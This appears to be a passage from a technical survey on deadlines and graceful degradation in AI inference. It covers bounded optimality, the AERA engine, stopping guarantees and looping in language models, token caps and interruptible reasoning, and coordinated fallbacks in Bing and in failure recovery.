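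(gain in quality) × (probability that the deadline has not arrived when the procedure finishes).

For the medium procedure after the fast one, this is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which raises 0.16 to 0.25. The algorithm records the best value of any list that ends with a given procedure at a given time, and uses these records to work out longer lists. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of procedures, multiplied by their total running time. For 40 procedures that take 1 to 40 seconds, the algorithm takes on the order of a million steps, and it finishes them before the engine starts.

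In a simulated mail sorter that used a formula in place of real networks, the performance of both the best list and the best single procedure peaked at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the list performed about 7% better with no extra computing power. When the intervals between letters became less regular, the list's performance hardly changed and its advantage increased. The simulation also included a procedure that took no time and sent the letter to a reject bin, so the machine always had an action available.

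### Why a constant factor doesn't matter, and when it does

A slightly faster chip can change which list is best, so strict optimality is hard to prove for anything complicated. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser property, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let V\*(*l*, *M*, *n*) be a program's worst score in any environment of complexity *n*. The program has the property if there are fixed numbers *k* and *n*₀ such that

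V\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ V\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*) for every program *l*′ and every *n* above *n*₀,

where *kM* is the same machine made *k* times as fast. In other words, a faster machine would make up for all of the program's shortcomings, and the speed-up needed doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task.

Complexity theory ignores constant factors in the same way. It treats two sorting methods as equally good if one always takes twice as long as the other, but not if the ratio of their running times keeps growing with the length of the list. Results therefore don't depend on the chip or on small programming choices, and a designer can combine components without redoing the proof whenever one adds some overhead.

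The tolerance also allows a universal program, which doesn't need redesigning for each distribution of deadlines. Following the doubling schedule for contract algorithms, it runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2, 4, 8 and so on. In the mail example, nothing fits into 1 second, the fast procedure is best for 2 and 4 seconds, and the slow one is best for 8. On a machine four times as fast, these runs finish after 0.5, 1 and 2.75 seconds. At every moment, the universal program on this machine has a result at least as good as the fast-then-medium list has on the original machine. To stop at the right time, it needs either a signal when the deadline arrives or a target for answer quality.

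Without the faster machine, the runs finish after 2, 4 and 11 seconds, and the probability of a correct reading is 0.16 instead of 0.25. In an engine with a queue, a program that needs four times as much computing per request also cuts capacity to a quarter, which can make the backlog grow without bound.

### What the proofs cover

The general definitions apply to almost any environment, but the optimal lists apply only to what Russell and Subramanian call episodic environments. An action ends each episode, and the next episode starts from a state drawn at random from a fixed distribution, whatever the engine did before. The total score is the sum of the scores from all episodes. The procedures run one at a time on the same initial observation. The designer knows their running times, their average qualities and the distribution of deadlines. If the deadline is random, the machine acts as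 soon as a signal announces it.

The mail sorter can never build up a backlog in such an environment, because each new letter ends the work on the previous one. The environment therefore excludes retries, evictions and lost caches, where unfinished work slows later requests.

The designer may be able to learn the procedures from examples. Suppose that, with high probability, each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and each quality estimate is within 0.01 of the true value. Russell and Subramanian prove that the resulting program is within 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 of the optimum, again with high probability. The training examples must come from the same distribution as the later letters, and the deadline distribution must still be known.

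A program that is optimal for the expected load may behave badly under any other, including overload. In the table for the mail example, the medium procedure alone and the fast-then-medium list are both optimal, with a value of 0.25, so bounded optimality gives the designer no reason to prefer either. If letters arrive twice as fast, so that each deadline falls within 5 seconds, the medium procedure never finishes in time and its value drops to zero. The fast-then-medium list drops to 0.12, which is the best that any list can achieve at that load.

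With a fixed deadline, an even smaller change can make an optimal program worthless, as when the slow procedure is the best choice for a deadline of 7 seconds but the deadline turns out to be 6.9. A small error does less harm when the deadline is random. If the designer's distribution has 5% of the probability in the wrong place, the chosen list falls short of the optimum by at most 2 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.07, since no procedure has a quality above 0.7.

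One reply is that the designer should include overload among the possible environments. If half of all letters arrive during busy periods, the fast-then-medium list has an average value of 0.185 and the medium procedure alone only 0.125, so the more robust program is now optimal. But the designer then needs to know the probability of overload, and a rare overload has little effect on an average. Suppose the medium procedure is right 55% of the time instead of 50%. At the ordinary load, running it alone is then slightly better than running the fast one first (0.275 against 0.265). Unless more than about 8% of letters arrive during busy periods, the optimal program is the medium procedure alone, which reads no letters during those periods.

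The asymptotic definition uses the worst score, so it can't leave out a rare environment in this way. But if some environment is so severe that every program scores zero in it, they all have the same worst score, and the guarantee doesn't distinguish between them.

### Engines that rank their own inferences

An engine could also keep adjusting its priorities as its load and knowledge change. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, an architecture for engines that run continuously and learn as they work. Graceful degradation is one of AERA's four stated aims. The group published the work again in *Bounded seed-AGI* (2014). A related paper, *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious* (Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues, 2013), argues that an agent must account for the resources its own reasoning uses.

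AERA stores most of its knowledge as small rules that link a cause to an effect. When an observation matches a rule's cause, the engine predicts the effect. When a goal matches the effect, the cause becomes a new goal. Each match creates a job, and its result may match further rules and create more jobs, so there is usually more to infer than the engine has time for. The engine always runs the jobs with the highest priority. For a job that makes a prediction,

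priority = urgency × likelihood × utility of the rule.

- Urgency is 1 − (time left) / (longest time left for any input + a small constant).
- Likelihood is 1 for a direct observation. For a prediction, it is the product of the reliabilities of the rules that led to it, where reliability is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of attempts plus one.
- Utility depends on the most valuable unmet goal that the rule has produced, compared with the same figure for other rules.

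Suppose the longest time left is 9 seconds, the constant is 1 second, and two jobs use rules with a utility of 1. One job starts from a prediction that expires in 2 seconds and was derived using two rules, each correct in all 9 attempts. Its priority is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65. The other starts from a direct observation that is valid for 8 more seconds. Its priority is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so this job waits.

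Unlike Russell and Wefald's value of computation, this product doesn't include an estimate of whether the inference will change an action, or a penalty for the time it takes. Nivel and colleagues deal with the missing time penalty by making all jobs short and of similar length. The product is quick to calculate, so the engine avoids the regress much as a chess program does with a fixed rule.

When likelihood and utility are equal, the engine serves the earliest deadline first, a policy that can miss most deadlines under overload. Differences in likelihood and utility may improve the order, but no theorem shows that they prevent such widespread misses. The published description also contains an error. According to the text, urgency falls to zero once a deadline has passed, so the engine eventually cancels the job. But the printed formula gives an expired input an urgency of 1, the highest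 possible, which would put useless work at the front of the queue.

AERA measures how late its jobs run and what share of them it cancels. When the system is congested, a controller can reduce the load by making the engine ignore unlikely predictions, disabling unreliable rules, deleting rules that have long gone unused, or lowering the priority of some top-level goals. The prototype could record these measurements, but the experiments did not use them for control.

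In the experiments, the prototype watched two people hold an interview through avatars and then took over either role. It first learned to give and follow instructions for moving blocks, after watching for about two and a half minutes. In a harder test, it learned to conduct an interview about recycling with a vocabulary of 100 words, after about 20 hours and 8,000 turns. Nivel and colleagues found no errors in its later performance in either test. When a person deliberately gave long answers, the prototype predicted that the interview would run over its time limit and interrupted. This shows it could plan around a deadline in the conversation, but they report no test of the engine under overload or with less computing power.

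Nivel and colleagues also did not try to prove that the engine would meet its deadlines. Conventional real-time systems rely on such proofs, but the proofs require a known set of jobs, and AERA keeps creating new ones. They promise only a best effort, and restrict the architecture to tasks that don't require strictly predictable behaviour. They give no bound on the backlog, on lateness or on how many goals the engine must abandon.

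Overload might damage what the engine has learned. If it has processed no evidence for a prediction by the deadline, it counts the prediction as a failure, although the evidence may have been in a job that it cancelled for lack of time. Nivel and colleagues recognize this ambiguity and adjust the likelihood of the record that the event did not happen, but the rule that made the prediction still loses reliability. If a type of prediction starts to fail more often, the engine gives higher priority to jobs that look for new rules, and new rules create more jobs. A surge could therefore leave extra work behind, as retries and lost caches do in LLM serving engines. But the engine also takes rules out of service when they lose too much reliability, which lowers the load. The published experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

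## Language models that set their own running time

To prove that a language model will answer on time, an engineer has to bound both the time per token and the number of tokens. The time per token is fairly predictable. *TimeBill* (Fan, Zou and Ma, 2025) fitted simple formulas to a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU, with average errors of 1.2% for prefill and 1.7% for a decode step. The number of tokens is much harder to bound, because the text ends when the model emits an end token, and the chance of that at any step depends on everything written so far. When a loop in an ordinary program has no obvious end, a programmer can often work out a limit by reading its exit condition, but a language model's exit condition is spread over billions of weights.

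Reasoning models have made running times more variable because developers train them to write out intermediate steps before the answer. These steps may take a few hundred tokens for one question and tens of thousands for the next.

### Certain to stop, but not by any particular time

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, including the end token. Let p(t) be the probability that the text ends at step *t* if it hasn't ended before. The text goes on forever with probability

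(1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × (1 − p(3)) × …

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) explains that this product is zero exactly when some p(t) equals 1 or the sum p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + … is infinite. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) calls a model tight if it is certain to stop in this sense.

A model can fail the condition even if the end token always has some chance. In one of Du and colleagues' toy examples, the chance of stopping is 50% at the first step, then 27%, 12%, 5% and so on, shrinking ever closer to zero. In another it shrinks more slowly, from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The share of texts still running is then:

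| After step | Chance shrinks quickly | Chance shrinks slowly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 32% | 25% |
| 10 | 29.8% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 29.8% | 0.1% |

In the first example, about 30% of texts never end. In the second, every text ends with probability one, but the mean length is infinite. About one text in a million is still unfinished after a million tokens, which take nearly seven hours to generate at 25 milliseconds per token. An engineer who knows only that a model is certain to stop therefore can't derive a deadline, or even an average running time.

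Du and colleagues prove that Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, are tight whenever the number of layers is fixed. A Transformer's vocabulary is finite, so its inputs come from a bounded set, and a fixed number of continuous layers turns them into another bounded set, however long the text gets. The scores that determine the probabilities therefore stay within fixed limits, and the end token's probability never falls below some constant c greater than zero. So the chance that the text continues past n tokens is at most (1 − c)ⁿ, and the mean length is at most 1/c.

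This would be a useful bound on running time if c were large enough, but the theorem proves only that c exists. If c is 2 in a billion, the mean length could be as high as 500 million tokens, which would take about 145 days to decode.

### How decoding rules remove the guarantee

The theorem also assumes that the engine draws each token from the model's full distribution, but engines often don't. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues prove in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) that all of these rules can produce endless text from a model that would otherwise be certain to stop.

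Suppose that at every step the end token has a probability of 1% and each of 60 other tokens has 1.65%. Sampling from all 61 tokens produces texts that average 100 steps. Top-k sampling with k = 50 draws only from the 50 most likely tokens, which never include the end token, so no text ends.

To test whether this happens in practice, Welleck and colleagues let small recurrent networks continue passages from Wikipedia. With greedy decoding, 12% of the continuations from one type of network ran past 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training example. With full sampling, none did. GPT-2, a Transformer with 117 million parameters, reached the 500-token limit in 38% of greedy runs. These models are obsolete, but engines still use the same decoding rules.

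One remedy is to keep the end token on the list of candidates at every step, which restores the guarantee for top-k and nucleus sampling. Greedy decoding needs a different remedy because it always picks the most likely token. Welleck and colleagues changed the network so that the end token's probability rises with every step and is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ at step *t*. With ε = 0.0025, the value they used for GPT-2, it passes 50% within 277 steps. Greedy decoding must then choose it, so the change in effect builds a length limit into the network. None of the continuations reached the 500-token limit, but the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 20.9 to 27.3.

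### Why no test can tell in advance

It would help if an engine could check beforehand whether a chain of reasoning will end. If a Transformer samples from its full output distribution, the chain ends with probability one, but the engine can't infer from this when it will end. With greedy decoding, the chain may never end, and no test can correctly determine in every case whether it will.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. A model that could follow any program's instructions without error could write each intermediate state into its reasoning and emit the end token only when the program stops. A program that could always predict whether this model's reasoning ends would therefore also decide whether every program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

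The argument applies only to engines with unlimited memory, which real engines don't have. A greedy decoder that uses only the last 1,000 tokens must eventually either stop or repeat a 1,000-token sequence, after which it loops forever. Whether it stops is therefore decidable in principle. But with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens there are about 10^5,176 such sequences, so the first repeat may come too late to be useful.

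### Caps move the failure into the answer

Operators limit the running time by capping the number of tokens. With a cap of 10,000 tokens and 25 milliseconds per token, decoding ends within 250 seconds whatever the model writes. However, the model may reach the cap before it gives an answer.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured how often this happens with Qwen3-8B, a model that can either reason first or answer directly. They gave it 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, with one cap on reasoning and answer together:

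| Cap | Responses that finished, with reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 tokens | 1.4% | 18.0% | 87.5% |
| 512 tokens | 37.4% | 56.9% | 93.1% |

Reasoning caught up with direct answers only at a cap of 2,048 tokens, where it used 744 tokens on average instead of 153.

Its accuracy under a cap is a weighted average of two groups:

accuracy = (share that finished × their accuracy) + (share cut off × their accuracy).

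With a cap of 512 tokens, the 37.4% of responses that finished were right 99.0% of the time and the rest were right 31.8% of the time, which gives an overall accuracy of 0.374 × 0.990 + 0.626 × 0.318 = 0.569. An operator can use this weighted average to estimate the effect of a cap from a small sample of uncapped reasoning lengths and the accuracy of cut-off responses. In 20 trials with 50 problems each, the estimates were typically within 3.5 percentage points.

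A more capable model can do worse under the same token cap. Qwen3.5-27B writes longer chains, and with a cap of 512 tokens it finished only 0.7% of its responses and scored 18.4%. An operator who upgrades the model without raising the cap may therefore get worse answers.

*Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal on contest mathematics. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 53% of the problems without reasoning, but 17% when limited to half the tokens its reasoning normally took. Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads the model. A simpler explanation is that the limit often left no room for an answer, and their experiment doesn't separate the two. Models also differed greatly, and Grok 4.1 still solved 80–90% with 30% of its usual tokens.

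If the main problem is that models run out of tokens before they finish answering, a separate token limit for the answer should help. Nie, Liu and colleagues stop the reasoning at its own limit and pass the reasoning so far to a second run of the model, which writes the answer. On 500 competition problems, this scored 12.2 percentage points higher than a single limit shared by reasoning and answer when the reasoning limit was 2,048 tokens, which cut off 91% of the reasoning chains that reached this stage. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, which cut off 55%, the gain was only 2.2 points.

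Another program can also use the unfinished reasoning. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, gave it to a decision model that answers multiple-choice questions. At a limit of 1,500 tokens, this was 8.6 points more accurate than forcing the original model to answer, on questions where its reasoning was cut off. But given only the question, the decision model was right 68.0% of the time, which was on average more accurate than forced answers after 500 tokens of reasoning. Some of the gain may therefore come from the decision model's existing knowledge.

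Training a model to reason briefly preserves accuracy much better than cutting it off. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a cap of 2,048 tokens reduced the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B on four mathematics tests from 62.4% to 31.9%. Versions trained to reason briefly used about as many tokens as the capped model, but their accuracy stayed within 1.4 points of the uncapped original. Such training shortens typical answers but doesn't set a maximum, so the operator still needs a cap to meet a deadline.

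### Reasoning that goes in circles

Some chains are long because the model repeats itself. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. They used problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the engine picks tokens (zero means greedy decoding). All the open reasoning models they tested looped at low temperature. The rate was 76% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 37% for one with 32 billion. One small model looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model whose output it was trained on looped in 4%. The small model also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

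Pipis and colleagues attribute much of this to imperfect learning. Suppose that at some point in the training examples, the reasoning takes the one correct next step 70% of the time and returns to an earlier step 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the correct step from four others, training spreads the 70% over all five, so each gets 14%. Returning to the earlier step is then the most probable choice, and greedy decoding selects it every time.

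With full sampling, the model goes back only 30% of the time, so it gets out of the loop, but it takes the correct step just 14% of the time. This matches what Pipis and colleagues saw in real models, where higher temperatures removed most of the looping but the small models still needed far more tokens than the model they had learned from.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 tasks that tend to provoke loops, such as long division to many digits and logical paradoxes. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on about 5% of the tasks, and four other commercial services looped on 12–23%. Open reasoning models looped on 15–62%. On AIME problems, the rates were 0–10%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may loop less.

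Once a loop begins, it tends to last. Duan and colleagues found that the model's uncertainty about the next token drops almost to zero, so the end token has almost no chance of being chosen. The constant c in the Transformer theorem can therefore be tiny in ordinary use. An engine could monitor for signs of looping. Sentences start to repeat in meaning before they repeat word for word, and in two open models, simple classifiers using the network's internal activations distinguished looping from normal reasoning with about 99% accuracy or better.

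A looping request also harms other users. A request's memory-time, meaning the memory it holds summed over the time it runs, grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. With a 1,000-token prompt, a response that loops until a 20,000-token cap uses about 460 times as much memory-time as a 400-token answer.

A well-placed cap can prevent most of this waste. According to *Know When to Stop* (2026), Nemotron-4B either finished hard problems in under 2,000 tokens, with 88% accuracy, or ran on for 10,000 to 25,000 tokens and was right 0.6% of the time. If half the responses take 1,500 tokens and half take 17,000, a cap of 3,000 reduces the mean from 9,250 tokens to 2,250 and lowers accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. A tight cap severely reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy, because many of its long chains were on their way to a correct answer. An operator therefore has to measure accuracy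 at different response lengths before choosing a cap.

Certain prompts can also make a model reason far longer than usual, whether by accident or by design. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research and mentions a report of tens of thousands of reasoning tokens from a single harmless-looking prompt. The answer may still be correct, so an operator who monitors only accuracy won't notice. Gu and colleagues reserve the term "worst case" for a proven maximum, because most studies show only the longest run found. Whether a long run brings down a service depends on how much spare time the service has, whether delays build up in queues and what happens to late answers. Gu and colleagues also distinguish limits on the work that enters an expensive stage from limits on the results that leave it. For example, a cap on the visible answer alone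 doesn't limit the reasoning before it.

### Stopping a reasoning model early

Dean and Boddy required an anytime algorithm to pause and resume with little overhead, to return an answer whenever it stops, and to improve with time. Reasoning models meet the first requirement fairly well. An engine can stop after any token and continue later from the KV cache if it hasn't reused that memory in the meantime.

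The second requirement is harder, because an unfinished chain of reasoning isn't an answer. The engine has to close the reasoning and let the model write one. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) tested this on mathematics and programming problems with several open models, including Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral. For each problem, the researchers recorded a complete chain of reasoning, cut it at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, and had the model answer.

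When models were interrupted early on hard problems, they often carried on reasoning inside the answer, or in code comments for programming tasks, which made answers up to ten times longer than normal. If an answer normally takes 300 tokens and 7.5 seconds, the user might wait 75 seconds after the interruption. Wu and colleagues also tried starting the answer for the model, for instance by opening the box that holds a mathematical result. This made mathematical answers shorter but less accurate, and had little effect on code. An engineer who needs a quick reply therefore has to reserve time for the answer and cap that time too.

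Accuracy mostly rose with the share of reasoning completed, so the models mostly met the third requirement. The exceptions came from Magistral, which did slightly better on some hard tasks when interrupted than when allowed to finish. The curve differs from a performance profile because its horizontal axis shows the share of reasoning completed instead of time, and someone who interrupts a model after a minute can't know whether it has done 30% or 90% of its reasoning. Wu and colleagues repeated the test by interrupting the models at fixed token counts and found consistent trends.

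Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) found much less regular behaviour in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, where they cut reasoning off after fixed numbers of tokens, up to 1,600 for science and mathematics questions. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS-20B, which Wu and colleagues also tested, averaged 43.5% across all the cut-off points but only 28.4% at the last one, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. For hard questions, 1,600 tokens may be an early stage of the reasoning, so accuracy could dip there and recover later, but neither group tested this directly.

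Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues propose a summary score, the Anytime Index, which hides such dips because it uses the best accuracy reached so far at each point. GPT-OSS-20B scores 58.2 on these science questions. An engine could match the best-so-far curve on their trip-planning task because a program can check how many of the traveller's constraints an itinerary satisfies, but the science questions have no such check.

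Asking a model to hurry is less reliable than stopping it. When Wu and colleagues inserted a request for a faster answer, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS usually wrote less, while Magistral hardly changed. Accuracy stayed about the same on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on contest mathematics and programming, mostly because the models sometimes broke off their reasoning within a few tokens and gave a wrong answer. A request made when 90% of the reasoning was complete sometimes lengthened the response, because the model used extra tokens to discuss the request.

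Models also performed poorly when the task changed partway through. In these tests, the original problem contained a wrong detail, such as a number, and a correction arrived during the reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 60%, with the largest losses when the correction came late. In roughly 80% of the errors, the reasoning cast doubt on the correction or continued from the original problem. Adding a sentence, worded as if the model had written it, to confirm that the correction came from the user eliminated the loss of accuracy on the two easier mathematics sets but not on contest problems or programming. With this sentence, continuing usually took fewer tokens than starting again would have.

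A reasoning model can come closer to the classical definition if the engine first gets a direct answer and keeps it in reserve. In the three-stage method that Nie, Liu and colleagues tested, the model first gets 256 tokens to answer a grade-school problem without reasoning. It finished 89% of the problems at this stage, with 94% accuracy, and only the rest went on to the reasoning and answer stages. After the first stage, the engine usually has an answer it can return at any moment, though the answer's quality has no proved lower limit.

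### Writing to a known budget

Developers can also train a model to handle interruptions. AnytimeReasoner (2025) cuts off the model's reasoning at random points during training and rewards the model if a correct answer can be drawn from the reasoning so far. This favours reasoning that reaches useful results early. In *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026) instead tell the model its token budget at the start and adjust the budgets during training according to how well it handles problems of each difficulty. They report accuracy up to 8.3% higher than AnytimeReasoner's under tight budgets, and 34% fewer tokens than unlimited reasoning.

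In classical terms, AnytimeReasoner is meant to produce an interruptible algorithm, while Rahman and colleagues train a contract algorithm. Their model may plan its reasoning for 4,000 tokens and have little usable output if stopped after 1,000. Both methods maximize average accuracy over many budgets and questions, so neither guarantees a minimum accuracy at any particular budget.

TimeBill starts from a budget in seconds and leaves the model's training alone. It processes each request as follows:

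1. While the large model does its prefill, a small model reads the prompt and predicts the length of the answer in blocks of 16 tokens.
2. TimeBill multiplies the prediction by a safety factor of 5, up to the cap on answer length.
3. From its timing formulas, it calculates how much of the prompt's KV cache it must discard for an answer of that length to fit into the budget. It never discards more than 95%.
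4. The large model writes its answer using what remains of the cache.

Discarding cache saves time because a decode step takes longer when there is more cache to read. Suppose a step takes 25 milliseconds plus half a millisecond for every 1,000 cached tokens. With a 30,000-token prompt, a 200-token answer takes about 8 seconds. Discarding 95% of the prompt's cache cuts this to about 5.2 seconds. Even with all of it discarded, the answer would take at least 5 seconds, so meeting a 4-second budget would require a shorter answer.

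Fan and colleagues tested TimeBill with budgets of 5 to 10 seconds on tasks with long prompts, counting an answer as empty if it wasn't complete in time. TimeBill had the highest average quality of the methods tested and finished about as many answers as a method that always discarded 95% of the cache. With a 5-second budget, raising the safety factor from 1 to 5 improved quality and completion, but above 5, quality fell because TimeBill discarded too much of the cache.

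Fan and colleagues call the padded estimate a worst-case execution time, but the length it assumes is a true limit only when the padded prediction reaches the cap. If the predictor expects 100 tokens and the cap is 8,192, TimeBill plans for 500, and the model can still write 600. Their published check of the estimate doesn't test this case, because it used a cap of 64 tokens. The smallest possible prediction is 16 tokens, and five times that is 80, so the estimate always assumed the longest answer allowed.

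The formulas also include only the request's own prompt and cache, but in a busy engine the time per step depends on the other requests in the batch too. At the step times Dai and colleagues measured, a 400-token cap limits decoding to about 19 seconds if each step contains at most 128 tokens, but to 118 seconds if steps contain 1,024.

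## Planned fallbacks: what operators give up first

A token cap or time limit can stop one request from running too long, but thousands of ordinary requests can still exceed what a service can handle. The operator then has to decide which users get reduced service and what they lose.

Suppose an engine that can complete 10 requests a second receives 15. The operator could refuse a third of them. Or, if a smaller model needs only a quarter of the work per request, the operator could send 44% of the requests to it, which also brings the total work down to 10 (15 × 0.56 + 15 × 0.44 / 4). Everyone then gets an answer, but almost half of the answers come from a weaker model. The main choices are:

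| Fallback | Who loses | New risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse requests | Users who are turned away | Clients try again and add load, unless something limits retries |
| Delay requests | Users who need an answer soon | Answers arrive after clients have given up |
| Shorten reasoning | Users with hard questions | Wrong answers that look finished |
| Use a smaller model | Users whose questions are too hard for it | The smaller model's servers overload too |
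| Drop features | Users who rely on them | Other parts of the product still expect the feature |
| Serve stored answers | Users who need current information | Out-of-date answers |

Switching to a smaller model partway through a conversation also adds work at first, because the smaller model can't use the larger one's KV cache and has to process the whole conversation again. An operator who waits until the engine is full to switch may therefore make the overload worse for a while.

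Users notice a refusal or a long wait and can go elsewhere, but they may not notice that an answer is out of date or came from a smaller model.

### Too many combinations to test

For years, each service behind Bing had its own fallbacks. When a service's load passed a threshold, it might switch off a feature, do a rougher calculation or reuse stored results for longer. This kept Bing available more than 99.95% of the time, but nobody could predict how good the results would be when several services used their fallbacks at once.

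Ten independent on-off switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Bing's engineers usually try a change on 0.5% of traffic for one to three days before extending it, so trying every combination in turn would take between three and eight years. Switches also interact, so testing each one separately isn't enough. For example, if one service passes on fewer documents and another ranks them with a simplified model, the two changes together might lose the page the user wanted, even if each is harmless alone.

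HiLO, which Risvik and colleagues describe, replaces these separate decisions with six product states, labelled L0 (full service) to L5. Each state fixes how far every participating service cuts back. Bing has used it since 2025. Web search coordinates about a dozen major services and models, each with two to six levels of its own. Twelve services would have 4,096 possible combinations with two levels each, and about 2.2 billion with six.

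Engineers build the states in three stages:

1. The team behind each service lists work it could skip, estimates the saving and the harm, and tests both.
2. Teams whose services call each other agree on joint cuts. For example, a caller may send fewer documents to an expensive model.
3. The product's owners combine these levels into states, test them on copied traffic and then on a small share of real users, and change or discard any state that does too much harm.

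This can take weeks or months. One service had more than 90,000 small workflows, and finding out what it could skip took three months.

For one ranking model, the states have these effects compared with full service:

| State | Calls to the model | Time per call | Loss of relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | −3% | No change | Under 0.1 points |
| L2 | −7% | No change | Under 0.1 points |
| L3 | −13% | No change | Under 0.1 points |
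| L4 | −22% | −7% | 0.1–0.25 points |
| L5 | −29% | −12% | 0.1–0.25 points |

(Relevance here is OneDCG, Bing's main score for search results. The shorter times per call come from skipping some of the model's layers, which the engineers had validated but not yet deployed.)

Skipping the model entirely would lower relevance by far more than 0.5 points, so the intermediate steps are worthwhile. But at twice the normal traffic, a 29% cut in calls still leaves 1.42 times the normal number, so Bing still needs spare capacity to survive such a surge.

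### How load selects a state

Each service reports a load factor, a single number that rises with its risk of overload. A service limited by its processor can base the number on processor use, one limited by the network on queue length, and a model on GPU use. HiLO combines the reports and selects a state every two minutes. It then sends each service its level, which the service applies itself, so user requests never wait for HiLO.

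Whether HiLO degrades the service depends on load rather than traffic. In one Asian datacenter, it degraded the service when a model became overloaded, even though traffic was only 0.94 times its usual peak.

If HiLO fails, the services go back to choosing their own levels. Even when it works, each service applies the more restrictive of HiLO's level and its own. This protects a service that overloads between HiLO's decisions, but it can also produce an untested combination of levels. HiLO therefore makes untested combinations much rarer but does not rule them out.

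A simple controller could keep switching between full and degraded service. Suppose the load would be 110% of capacity at full service, and a degraded state lowers it to 95%. If the controller treated this drop as the end of the surge, it would restore full service, and the load would return to 110%. HiLO moves only towards more degraded states while load is rising, and operators set a damping factor that slows its return to full service.

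Damping can't solve a lasting capacity shortage. During more than 30 hours of maintenance at one US datacenter, two others took over its traffic. One of them had too little capacity for a GPU-intensive model, and its degradation state kept switching for hours until engineers added capacity. Bing could have prevented the switching by staying degraded longer, but its managers considered the lost revenue worse. The relevance loss stayed below 0.4 points throughout.

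### Results in Bing

HiLO handles about two traffic surges a week. In January 2026 there were nine, lasting from about 10 minutes to three hours, with traffic between 1.02 and 2.38 times the usual peak. Relevance dropped most during the biggest surge, by 0.425 points, which was within the target of at most 0.5. In the earlier incident, when the services degraded independently, relevance dropped by 1.11 points.

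Those overloads differed in more than whether HiLO was used, so the comparison is only suggestive. A fairer one comes from capacity tests in two datacenters, where engineers gradually raised traffic to about twice the usual peak. Relevance hardly fell without HiLO (by 0.05 points or less) and didn't fall at all with it. HiLO more clearly reduced the share of queries that returned no results because a service had failed. Traffic rises faster in real surges than it did in these tests, so the tests may understate the benefit of coordination.

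Relevance also doesn't measure everything users lose. In experiments on real users, a measure of how often results included very fresh content fell by about 11% in state L1 and 15% in L2. On mobile phones, people in L1 rephrased their searches 3.5% more often, a sign that the first results hadn't satisfied them. The number of daily users didn't change in the short term. Risvik and colleagues don't report these figures for L3 to L5, where the losses are probably larger.

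A fallback that works well can hide the problem that triggered it. At Bing, a shortage of model capacity degraded several datacenters every day for more than two weeks, but relevance and error rates stayed within their limits, so the shortage seemed less serious than it was. Its engineers now track how often, how far and for how long the product is degraded.

HiLO also controls Copilot Search, Bing's conversational search, which it degrades by making users less likely to call the model. Bing first moves the Copilot tab to the right, then switches off suggestions and some other features, and finally hides the tab.

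### When part of the hardware fails

Capacity can also drop suddenly when a machine breaks. Operators often split a model across several machines, each holding some of the layers. If one fails, the others can do no useful work, and a restart can take up to ten minutes.

*Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to recover from machine failures using the several copies of a model that a service usually runs. When a machine fails, KevlarFlow connects the remaining machines in its copy to a machine that holds the same layers in another copy. That machine serves both copies while a replacement starts up. During normal operation, KevlarFlow also duplicates each request's KV cache on another machine, so an interrupted answer can continue from where it stopped.

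In tests on 8 and 16 machines, KevlarFlow restored service in 29 to 35 seconds on average. Duplicating caches made requests 2–4% slower in normal operation. After a failure, the mean time to first token was up to 379 times shorter than with the usual approach, which loses the whole copy of the model.

That ratio comes from a test with two copies on eight machines and 2 requests a second. The two copies together began to build up queues at about 3 requests a second, so one copy alone could probably handle about 1.5. After the failure, the backlog kept growing with the usual approach, while KevlarFlow kept up. Because one delay was growing and the other was steady, the ratio between them depends heavily on how long the test lasted. The mean time for a complete answer improved by at most a factor of 3.1.

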